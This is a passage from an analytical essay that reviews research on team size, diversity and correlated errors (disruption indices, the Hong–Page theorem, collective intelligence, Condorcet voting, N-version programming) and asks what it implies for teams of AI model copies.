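The survey distorts the new measure much less, as Huang and Xie intended. Its average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, but a caption in their supplement gives the rise as only 0.019. The standard deviation across papers is about 0.15, so a rise of 0.06 would be a moderate effect and a rise of 0.019 a small one.

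Huang and Xie tested the new measure by checking whether it scored celebrated papers higher than ordinary ones. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one 98% of the time on the new measure and 73% of the time on the old one. For the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, the figures were 95% and 26%.

### The sodium condensate

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied with an example from physics. In 1995, a group used rubidium to produce the first Bose–Einstein condensate in a dilute gas, a cloud of atoms so cold that they behave like a single wave. Soon afterwards, another group made a sodium condensate more than a hundred times larger. The sodium paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the rubidium discovery rather than replacing it. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new measure.

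The difference comes from the averaging. The sodium paper scores −0.59 when compared with the rubidium paper alone, but +0.89 and +0.96 when compared with two of the less famous papers on trapping atoms that it also cites. The new measure gives every reference the same weight, so the positive scores from the less famous papers outweigh the negative score from the rubidium paper.

This happens to other papers too. If N papers cite F, and a of them also cite a particular reference, while b papers cite the reference without F, the score for that reference is

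(N − 2a) / (N + b).

A paper's score can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite it also cite the reference, so the reference needs more than half as many citations as the paper. A paper with 5,000 citations cannot get a negative score from a reference with 2,000, however heavily the paper relied on that reference. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers that Lin and colleagues examined, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and all but one of those had positive scores on the new measure.

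They also compared papers with equal numbers of references, using 9.4 million journal articles. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to score in the lowest 5% on the old index. The difference was largest for teams of ten or more.

### What remains unsettled

The sodium paper is a serious problem for the new measure. A measure of disruption should be able to recognise when a famous paper consolidated earlier work, and the new measure almost never does. Its success at identifying prizewinning papers doesn't answer this objection, because committees reward both disruptive and consolidating work. Lin and colleagues found that ignoring the old index's minus signs, which mark consolidating work, raised its success rate at identifying Nobel papers from 78% to 89%.

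The new measure may also give papers higher scores just because they are cited more. Suppose a hundred other papers cite one of F's references and none of them cites F. The score for that reference is 10/110, or 0.09, if ten papers cite F, and 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, if a thousand do. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list can't explain the prize results, but the number of citations is a more obvious possible explanation. It could also explain why larger teams score higher, since their papers are cited more.

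Deleting references at random probably also tilts the comparison towards large teams. An author who cites only ten papers presumably keeps the important ones, but random deletion can remove them, and a paper looks more disruptive than it is when its main source is missing from its reference list. Deleting half the sodium paper's references at random would give an even chance of losing the rubidium paper. Huang and Xie present the deletion as a diagnostic test and acknowledge that it raises scores by itself.

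Their data also complicate the claim that larger teams cite more. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, single authors had the longest reference lists on average. In the 1980s, they cited an average of 24.7 papers, compared with 22.3 for teams of ten or more. This makes it harder to attribute the whole small-team advantage to larger teams citing more. It doesn't refute that explanation, because a high average can come from many short lists and a few very long ones, and the index is most sensitive to short lists.

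The reply by Lin and colleagues has gaps too. They say the old index has no systematic relationship with the length of reference lists, which is hard to reconcile with Huang and Xie's steep curve or the earlier comparison of long and short articles. Their own comparison starts at 20 references, so it misses most of the range where that curve is steepest. It also shows only that larger teams write more of the most consolidating papers. Larger teams could also write more of the most disruptive ones, if their work is more prominent and so scores further from zero in both directions.

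A better test would compare the share of highly disruptive papers across team sizes, among papers with equal numbers of references and citations, starting with those that have short reference lists. Huang and Xie do not appear to have replied yet. For now, the claim that large teams consolidate more has better support than the claim that they disrupt less. Neither measure gives a good reason to think that large teams are much more disruptive.

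### Flat and hierarchical teams

Teams of the same size can divide their work very differently. In one, a professor plans the study and nine assistants collect the data. In another, most members help decide what to study. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) measured this difference in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* with a lead ratio, the share of authors who took part in leading activities such as conceiving, designing or writing up the research. A ten-person team with one leader has a ratio of 0.1, and a team in which everyone leads has a ratio of 1.

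They took the roles from 89,575 statements in which authors described their contributions. Most papers have no such statement, so they trained a program to estimate the ratio for another 16.4 million papers. Its estimates correlated imperfectly (0.66) with the ratios that authors reported.

Flat teams combined topics in more unusual ways and scored higher on the disruption index. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern held when Xu and colleagues compared the same researchers in teams of the same size. The disruption scores are subject to all the problems of the index, but the finding about topic combinations is separate evidence because it is based on the papers' topics rather than on who cited them.

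Xu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. A bold project may attract several people who want to lead it, whereas a routine one needs only a plan and some assistants. The historical trend is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues estimate that the share of teams with a lead ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, but *Not Just Large* (2026), which examined 150,817 papers with contribution statements, found teams becoming flatter in every country it covered.

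The kind of science a team produces also varies with its members' experience and status, even among teams of the same size. Baten (2025) found that teams with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive at every team size. In *The golden cage of science* (2026), an analysis of 5.3 million articles, papers whose first and last authors differed greatly in prestige had more impact but were less disruptive, again at every team size.

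### From authors to copies

A new author usually brings more than labour to a paper. They may bring a grant, specialised equipment, a different education and a reputation to protect, and a team that expected to need more people may also have chosen a bigger problem. Adding a copy of a model adds working time and uses more of the computing budget, but the other resources, background, incentives and choice of problem stay the same unless an operator changes them.

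How useful the human evidence is therefore depends on why team size matters. If large teams are cautious because they have to protect their funding and careers, a thousand copies of a model needn't be, unless their prompts tell them to deliver a fixed plan. If large teams chase popular ideas because of what they read, the copies are more likely to share the problem, because they have all learned from the same literature, in which famous work appears more often. Even a single copy might start from the popular ideas.

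In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends funding many small, largely disconnected projects. This makes sense for people because separate groups have different histories and will probably try different things. Separate groups of copies of one AI model may well try the same thing, like the 18 agents that independently gave their branches the same name. To get the benefit of separate groups, an operator has to give them different starting points, as OpenAI did with its groups on the Navier–Stokes problem.

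The advice to build flat teams may not apply to copies of one AI model either, because five copies with a say in the design of a study may all contribute the same idea, while five scientists would bring five sets of ideas. The team that rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was very hierarchical, with a single lead agent, and it did well. But it was developing an existing proof, which is the kind of work that Wu and colleagues associate with large teams.

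Even if Huang and Xie's result is right, it may not apply to copies of one AI model. They suggest that large teams may benefit from dividing labour, combining knowledge and having access to specialised resources. Copies can divide labour, but they bring little new knowledge unless they receive different documents or tools. Huang and Xie also put every paper with ten or more authors in one group, so their data are a poor guide to what 10,000 agents would do.

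Copies of one AI model make a much cleaner experiment possible. Trammell's proposed test with larger and larger groups of agents would hold education, funding and the research question constant, which nobody can do with scientists. An operator could then keep group size fixed and vary the members' models, documents or instructions. Together, the two tests would separate the effect of having more workers from that of having different ones, which is impossible with author counts.

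## Whether diverse groups solve problems better

Suppose a firm with a hard problem tests 1,000 applicants and can hire 20. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) describes conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random make a better team than the 20 with the highest scores. Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability", and people soon applied it far beyond mathematics. A brief to the US Supreme Court used it to argue for diversity in the armed forces, and political philosophers have used it to defend democracy against rule by experts. People have also used it to argue for building teams from different AI models.

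### Solvers on a ring

Hong and Page's model has a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each point represents a possible solution, such as an engine design, and its value is how good that solution is. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the steps 1, 4 and 11 first checks the next point and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks the point four places ahead of its current position, then eleven, then one again. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value of the points where it stops, taken over all 2,000 starting points.

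There are 1,320 such solvers. In a group, one member searches until it gets stuck, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until no member can find a better point. Hong and Page compared groups of the best solvers with groups chosen at random. The table gives the average values the groups reached over 50 trials.

| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
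| 20 members, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 members, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Groups of the best solvers lost because their members were too similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. On one ring, all nine of the best solvers used the step lengths 4 and 12, and some had the same three numbers in a different order. Together the nine used only five of the twelve possible step lengths, while nine random solvers use about eleven on average. A group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, so a group with more step lengths gets stuck in fewer places.

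The members of the random groups were also nearly as able as the best solvers. In a run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. Real applicants and AI models can differ much more. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) objects that the problem-solving task in Hong and Page's model is too simple to show how diversity trades off against ability.

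Another simplification is that the solvers never mistake a worse point for a better one, so the model describes a search with a perfect checker. It has little bearing on groups that have to judge answers nobody can check. For those groups, Page uses a separate mathematical identity that links diversity to the error of an average.

### A small example

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows where each of three solvers stops.

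| Start | Solver X | Solver Y | Solver Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
| Average value | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

X is the best solver. If two copies of X start at a, the first moves to b and stops, and neither the second nor a thousand more copies can get any further. Y is weaker than X and can't leave a, but it can move from b to c, and X can then reach d, the best solution. Together, X and Y reach d from every starting point.

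Z is exactly as able as Y and also differs from X, but adding Z to X changes nothing because both get stuck at b. To help, a new member has to be able to move on from the places where the others get stuck, not just differ from them.

Weaker solvers can also beat the best one without its help. In this example, Y and Z together reach c from a or b, and stay where they are if they start at c or d. Their average is 0.81, compared with 0.75 for X, so Romaniega is mistaken in writing that no group without X can outperform X here.

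### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about solvers in general. They assume that no solver ever makes a solution worse, and that a solver gains nothing by trying again once it has stopped. They also assume that no solver reaches the best solution from every start, but that from any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move to a different one. One solver must have a higher average result than all the others. The theorem also assumes that the pool can supply any number of solvers, including many copies of the same one.

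Under these conditions, with probability 1, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers chosen from a larger random draw. The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Suppose the pool has six solvers, one for each face, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty throws choose the random group. It will almost certainly include all six solvers (fewer than one in a thousand such groups would miss one), and a group with all six always finds the best solution. The other group is the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws. Solver 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so all 50 will be copies of solver 1. By assumption, 50 copies do no better than one, and one copy sometimes gets stuck, so the random group does better.

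The losing team in Hong and Page's theorem consists of copies of one solver. They call this an artefact of the simple version of the theorem, which allows only a finite number of solutions. In the general version, the best solvers become similar but need not be identical.

### Assumptions that nearly contain the conclusion

Thompson considers the theorem trivial. The assumptions guarantee that the whole pool always succeeds and that its best member sometimes fails, so it is unsurprising that the pool does better. The theorem also gives little guidance to an employer who has only six applicants and so can't pick a random group of 50.

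The original theorem was also false, because Hong and Page had overlooked ties. If solutions b and c are equally good, one solver might move from b to c and another from c to b. Each moves on from a point where the other stays, as the theorem requires, but neither finds anything better. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem. Grim and colleagues note in Page's defence that his 2007 book *The Difference* had already added an assumption that deals with the problem.

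A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation. If the highest point on the ring is more than 20 places ahead of the second highest, any solver that reaches the second highest point gets stuck there. With random values on a ring of 2,000 points, this happens about 99% of the time, but the theorem assumes it never happens. The simulation is therefore separate evidence, and Grim and colleagues treat it as the main support for the idea that diversity can trump ability.

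Romaniega lists the theorem's assumptions and shows that its probability theory serves only to fill one group with every kind of solver and the other with copies, and has nothing to do with diversity or ability. The same assumptions also imply that a large enough random group would find the perfect solution every time, and that all its members would agree on it. Few people would expect that of a real committee, which is a good reason to doubt that the assumptions describe one.

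A theorem can be useful even if it is easy to prove, and every theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (Barrett, 2025) argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem's relevance to democracy. But the result depends mostly on the assumption that somebody can always move on when the others are stuck, and a person choosing a team would want to find out whether that is true of the team.

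Copies of one AI model violate that assumption wherever they share a blind spot. If no copy can get past a step in a proof, the whole team is stuck, just as two copies of X are stuck at b. To get the theorem's guarantee, an operator has to find another model, a person or a tool that can take that step.

However, copies of a language model also violate the theorem's assumption that every copy does the same thing, which is why extra copies are useless in the theorem. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. With a language model, a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and a lead agent can assign each copy a different wall. If each copy has a small chance of getting past a sticking point, running many copies can get past it. They remain stuck only where that chance is practically zero.

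Romaniega makes a similar point about people. Under the theorem's assumptions, 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would do no better on the Navier–Stokes problem than one. Three years later, OpenAI's team of about 10,000 copies solved that problem. However much the extra copies contributed, they could try different approaches and exchange results, which the theorem's copies can't do.

### When the best solvers win

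Thompson reran the ring simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but disagreed about the cause. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. When Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than a typical random group. Thompson concluded that the random groups had benefited from randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than from diversity.

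The diversity measure is probably the cause. It treats the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. With steps up to 20, ten solvers can get the maximum diversity score while using only ten step lengths between them, whereas ten random solvers use about 16 on average. When Grim and colleagues instead chose groups to cover as many step lengths as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019), which Grim and colleagues cite, defends the same conclusion. This seems to settle the dispute in favour of diversity, as long as diversity means more available methods.

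Grim and colleagues raised a different objection, that the solvers with the highest scores on a random ring are merely lucky. You can't use the steps that work best on one ring to predict which will work best on the next. An expert on fuel efficiency, by contrast, should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

To make expertise possible, they smoothed the ring. They gave random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that good solutions tended to lie near other good solutions. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points with random heights. On smoother rings, the same solvers consistently did well. At a smoothing factor of 8, nearly all the best solvers used the steps 1 and 12. A step of 1 is good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12 can jump across a valley to the next slope.

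The groups of best solvers did slightly better than the random groups when the smoothing factor was above about 4. At a factor of 6, the best solvers' groups averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random groups averaged 0.756.

The result also depended on how many methods were available, and so on the longest possible step. As a rough rule, random groups won when that step was at least three times the smoothing factor. At a factor of 8, for example, the best solvers won with steps up to 12, but random groups won with steps up to 24. The larger the groups, the better random solvers did compared with the best ones. Random solvers also did better when all the members searched at once and then continued from the best point anyone had found, instead of taking turns. In many cases, mixed groups of the best and random solvers did better than groups of either kind alone.

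Applied to AI, these results suggest that a small team working on a familiar kind of problem should consist of copies of the best AI model available, while a large team working on a problem with no obvious method needs more variety. This is only an analogy, because nobody can measure the smoothness of an open problem in mathematics. Grim and colleagues warn against basing policy on models like theirs without evidence from real groups.

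### Communities of different models

Singer and Garzino Demo use this research to argue that developers should aim for communities of different AI models instead of a single superintelligent one. They expect such communities to search more widely and to be slower to settle on a wrong answer. They also think a community can be both cautious and bold. Most engineers of the 1890s had good reasons to doubt that powered flight was near, but the Wright brothers could pursue it anyway while others stuck to safer work. A community of AI models could likewise include some that pursue unlikely ideas and others that check the results.

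An operator can make AI agents differ by raising the temperature, by prompting copies to take different points of view, such as an economist's and a political theorist's, or by using models with different training data or designs. The last method produces the deepest differences.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that telling a model to criticise its own work is no substitute for cognitive diversity. If a mistake came from a gap in the training data, for example about a particular chemical reaction, the critic will generally have the same gap. They also don't count "mixture of experts" models, in which different parts of one network process different pieces of text, as a source of diversity. Those parts learn together from the same data and towards the same goal, so they are likely to share blind spots.

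The argument about shared gaps is convincing, but Hong and Page's result supports it less than Singer and Garzino Demo suggest. Singer and Garzino Demo write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups" on sufficiently difficult problems. In the theorem, however, the expert group consists of copies of one solver, and a problem counts as difficult if no solver succeeds from every starting point. Singer also co-wrote the study by Grim and colleagues, which found that groups of experts often do better than diverse groups.

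Another gap in the argument is that models can differ widely in ability. The random solvers on the ring were almost as good as the best ones, but a company's strongest model may be far ahead of any other model it can use. A weaker model is worth adding if it can take a step the stronger one can't, as Y does for X, but it only adds cost if it gets stuck in the same places, as Z does. Singer and Garzino Demo report no experiments that would show which case is more common.

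They also expect little overhead from working together, because AI models don't have the personal tensions that make diverse human teams difficult. But many teams of agents had high coordination overhead even without such tensions. Hong and Page note that people who represent a problem very differently may not understand each other's solutions, so a firm might do best to hire people who see problems in similar ways but use different methods to solve them. Copies of one model with different tools and instructions fit that description rather well.

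Singer and Garzino Demo accept that prompts can provide some of the benefits of diversity without a second model. This seems to conflict with their criticism of models that play devil's advocate. One way to reconcile the two is to prompt copies to try different approaches, and to use a different model when all the copies are stuck or their work needs checking.

How a group arranges its diverse members may also matter. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) ran a simulation and found that groups did best when agents with different abilities worked side by side. Agents with different knowledge did better in the long run when those who knew similar things were clustered together, because this preserved differences between clusters. A developer might therefore mix different models within each team but give each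 team its own set of documents.

### Diversity in human teams

Diversity seems to help real teams very little on average. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They looked separately at demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as differences in professional background) and cognitive diversity. All three correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, about 53% of the more diverse half of teams would perform better than the median team. The link was stronger for complex or creative work, though rarely large.

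Earlier reviews found a clearer difference between the kinds of diversity. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) found a correlation of 0.13 between task-related diversity and the quality of a team's work, and almost none for demographic diversity. But *Defying conventional wisdom* (van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg, 2012) found that this gap appeared in people's ratings of teams and largely vanished in objective measures of performance. Some of the apparent advantage of task-related diversity may therefore reflect raters' prejudice.

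A small average effect can also result from larger effects in opposite directions. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when groups had to estimate a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Proving theorems and fixing software are problems of the second type, so developers should be reluctant to replace a strong model with a weaker one for this work just to add variety.

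Most of the studies behind these averages compared teams that already existed, so they can't show that diversity caused the results. A manager may give the hardest projects to the most varied teams, or a successful firm may attract a wider range of applicants. Randomly assigning people to teams avoids this problem. *The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams* (Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag, 2013) describes an experiment that did this with business students who started small companies as part of their course. Teams with equal numbers of men and women had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by men. The researchers tested several explanations, including complementary skills and better monitoring, and found support for none. The experiment is good evidence that the mix of students mattered, but without a known mechanism the result is hard to apply to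 other kinds of diversity.

None of these studies is a good guide to teams of identical members, because no human team is made up of identical people. The small correlations show what happens when a team that already has some diversity gets a little more. The first bit of diversity could help much more than later additions, and copies of one model may lack even that.

### Collective intelligence

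Some teams might be better than others at working together, whatever the task. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five on a range of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences in performance, much as general intelligence does for individuals.

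This factor correlated only weakly (about 0.15) with the average intelligence of a group's members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, in groups that shared the conversation more evenly, and in groups with more women. The researchers attributed the last finding largely to women's higher scores on the emotion-reading test. They measured these traits without manipulating them, so the study doesn't show that sharing the conversation more evenly makes a group more intelligent.

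Other researchers have disputed the results. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from several of these studies and found much weaker support for a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three new studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither the number of women nor turn-taking had the expected effect.

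*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How well members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. The larger sample makes this the best evidence so far, although Woolley and another member of the original team co-wrote the paper. Individual ability probably matters more than the first study suggested, but other things clearly matter too.

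A group's collective intelligence may be related to its diversity. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues, 2019) found that collective intelligence was highest in groups with a moderate mix of thinking styles and lower in groups whose members thought very similarly or very differently. Very different thinkers may struggle to understand each other, a communication problem that Hong and Page left out of their model.

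### Unusual combinations in science

Studies of published research can include millions of teams, and they measure novelty more directly than most studies of office work. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers and measured how unusual it was for each pair of journals in a paper's reference list to appear together. Papers that mostly cited conventional pairs but also included a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited. Papers full of unusual pairs did less well. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

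The make-up of a team may matter too. *Gender-Diverse Teams Produce More Novel and Higher-Impact Scientific Ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) studied 6.6 million medical papers and found that mixed-sex teams produced more novel and more highly cited work than single-sex teams of the same size. Neither study assigned scientists to teams, so they can't rule out that ambitious projects attract more varied people. Highly cited work also isn't necessarily better, especially if prominent scientists have more varied collaborators.

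Surprising ideas may not come mainly from teams that combine specialists from different fields. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines* (Shi and Evans, 2023) analyses tens of millions of papers and patents. The researchers trained a model to predict which topics and sources would appear together, then looked for papers with combinations it had rated unlikely. These papers were more likely to be among the most cited, and they came most often from scientists in one field who solved a problem for readers in a distant one, rather than from mixed teams.

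Copies of one AI model have no obvious equivalent of these outsiders, because they have all learned from every field in their training data. This is partly an advantage, because a single copy can connect biology with physics without a collaborator. But outsiders can also be useful because they never learned what insiders take for granted. An operator can give a copy only a physicist's papers and tools and ask it to work on a biology problem, but the copy's weights will still contain biologists' usual assumptions.

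## How shared errors limit a group's accuracy

Unlike the solvers in Hong and Page's model, many real groups can't check their answers, so they have to average their guesses or take a vote. Neither method can remove an error that every member makes.

### The limit on averaging

Suppose visitors to a fair guess how many sweets are in each of several jars, and all the visitors are equally accurate. Everybody guesses too high when a jar has a false bottom, and too low when it holds unusually small sweets. Each person's error then has a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

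Statisticians measure the size of such errors by their variance, which here is the average squared error. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error across the jars, and let ρ be the fraction of it that comes from the shared part. This fraction is also the correlation between two people's errors. Averaging N guesses divides the private variance by N but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the group's error has the variance

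σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The average of M independent guesses would have the variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

However many people join, M never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Effective number of 10 members | Effective number of 1,000 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
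| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a typical guess is off by 100 sweets, the average of 1,000 independent guesses is typically off by about 3. If the guesses' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically off by about 32, and with a correlation of 0.9, by about 95. The last case is realistic for some copies of AI models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reported a typical correlation of about 0.9 when copies estimated unfamiliar quantities.

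Other ways of combining the guesses don't help. If everybody guesses 50 sweets too many, the median is also 50 too high, and so is the average without the most extreme guesses. People who know the true contents of earlier jars can correct a constant bias, but not an error that changes unpredictably from jar to jar.

A higher effective number doesn't always mean a better group. Suppose the shared part of each member's error has a variance of 90 and the private part a variance of 10, so the correlation between members' errors is 0.9. If every member becomes more erratic and the private variance rises to 90, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the upper limit on the effective number rises from 1.1 to 2. But the average of a very large group is no more accurate, because the shared variance is still 90. Raising the temperature of a language model could have this effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore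 count a change as reducing shared error only if the shared variance falls and the team's answers improve.

### Diversity in a single equation

The identity that Page uses for groups of this kind applies to a single question:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guesses − spread of the guesses.

The spread is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Krogh and Vedelsby used the identity to study groups of neural networks, and Page popularised it for groups of people.

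If the true number is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120, their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their average guess is 105, and both guesses are 15 away from it, so the spread is 15² = 225. The group's squared error is 250 − 225 = 25, which matches 5², since 105 is off by 5. Two copies of a model that both guess 90 have a spread of zero, so their squared error as a group is 100, the same as for one copy.

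The identity follows because each person's error is the group's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the average guess. These differences add up to zero, so squaring the errors and averaging them leaves only the group's squared error and the spread of the guesses.

Because the spread is never negative, a group's average is always at least as accurate as its typical member, but it can be less accurate than its best member. Suppose the second person guesses 60 instead of 120. The guesses are still 30 apart, so the spread is still 225. But the average is now 75, with a squared error of 625, and the person who guessed 90 would have done much better alone. Anyone can measure the spread without knowing the truth, but they can't judge from the spread alone whether the disagreement is useful.

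Averaged over many questions, the identity gives the same limit as the effective number. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the spread of their estimates can remove at most a tenth of their average squared error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a similar result about votes on yes/no questions. If voters make errors independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. If that probability is below one half, accuracy falls toward zero instead.

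Suppose each copy of an AI model has an 80% chance of being right on 80% of the questions it answers and a 30% chance on the other 20%. One copy then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of all the questions right on average. The table compares votes by such copies with votes by independent people who each have a 70% chance of being right on every question.

| Voters | Copies, easy questions | Copies, hard questions | Copies, all questions | Independent voters |
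|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% | 78% |
| 13 | 99% | 6% | 81% | 94% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The theorem holds separately for the easy and the hard questions. As the group grows, it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its overall accuracy approaches 80%. The group is slightly more accurate with 13 voters than with 101, because a small group of copies sometimes gets a hard question right by luck.

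A vote among many copies makes their errors look trustworthy. When 101 copies answer a hard question, a typical result is 71 to 30 in favour of the wrong answer. If the voters were independent and each right 70% of the time, that result would be overwhelming evidence that the majority was correct.

The copies' answers to any one question are still independent. Each copy draws its words at random, so if one copy gets a hard question wrong, the chance that the next copy does too is still 70%. But for somebody who doesn't know which questions are hard, a wrong answer makes it more likely that the question is a hard one. A copy gets 30% of all questions wrong, but 43% of those that another copy has got wrong.

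Errors can therefore be independent on each question and correlated across questions, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found with language models. An operator can detect this correlation only by testing the copies on many questions with known answers, not by asking many copies the same question. Even the correlation in the example, which is only about 0.19, keeps the accuracy of a vote of any size close to 80%.

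In this example, somebody who knew the exact percentages could do better than the majority. Easy questions produce votes of about 80 to 20 and hard ones about 70 to 30, so they could find the hard questions by their narrower margins and reverse the result. Real questions rarely fall into two such neat groups. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied a model in which difficulty varies gradually. Each voter has a hidden score, made up of a shared part and a private part, and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. If each voter is right with probability a, and ρ is the correlation between the scores, then the error of an infinitely large group is

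Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For voters who are right 70% of the time, this is about 5% if ρ is 0.1, 23% if it is 0.5 and 29% if it is 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues proved that no method of combining the votes can do better.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers met the same problem long before language models. Aircraft and power stations often have duplicate parts, so a spare can take over when one wears out. A second copy of a program doesn't protect against programming mistakes, because it contains the same ones. In 1978, engineers proposed N-version programming instead, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions at once and uses the output that the majority produce.

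By the mid-1980s, a few safety systems used pairs of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, a system for moving parts of the wings would disconnect itself if its two programs disagreed for too long. In Gothenburg, Sweden, railway signals turned red if two programs gave different results. The calculations supporting such designs assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

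In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile at an approaching object, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

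Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Several students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in pure mathematics but not always on a computer, which rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first program also failed.

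About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Different backgrounds did little to prevent these shared mistakes. They occurred across both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

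The experiment covered one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that users of N-version programming can't calculate its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. They didn't conclude that the method never works.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. They described each input by the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it, which later writers call its difficulty. If an input has a difficulty of d, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability d². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

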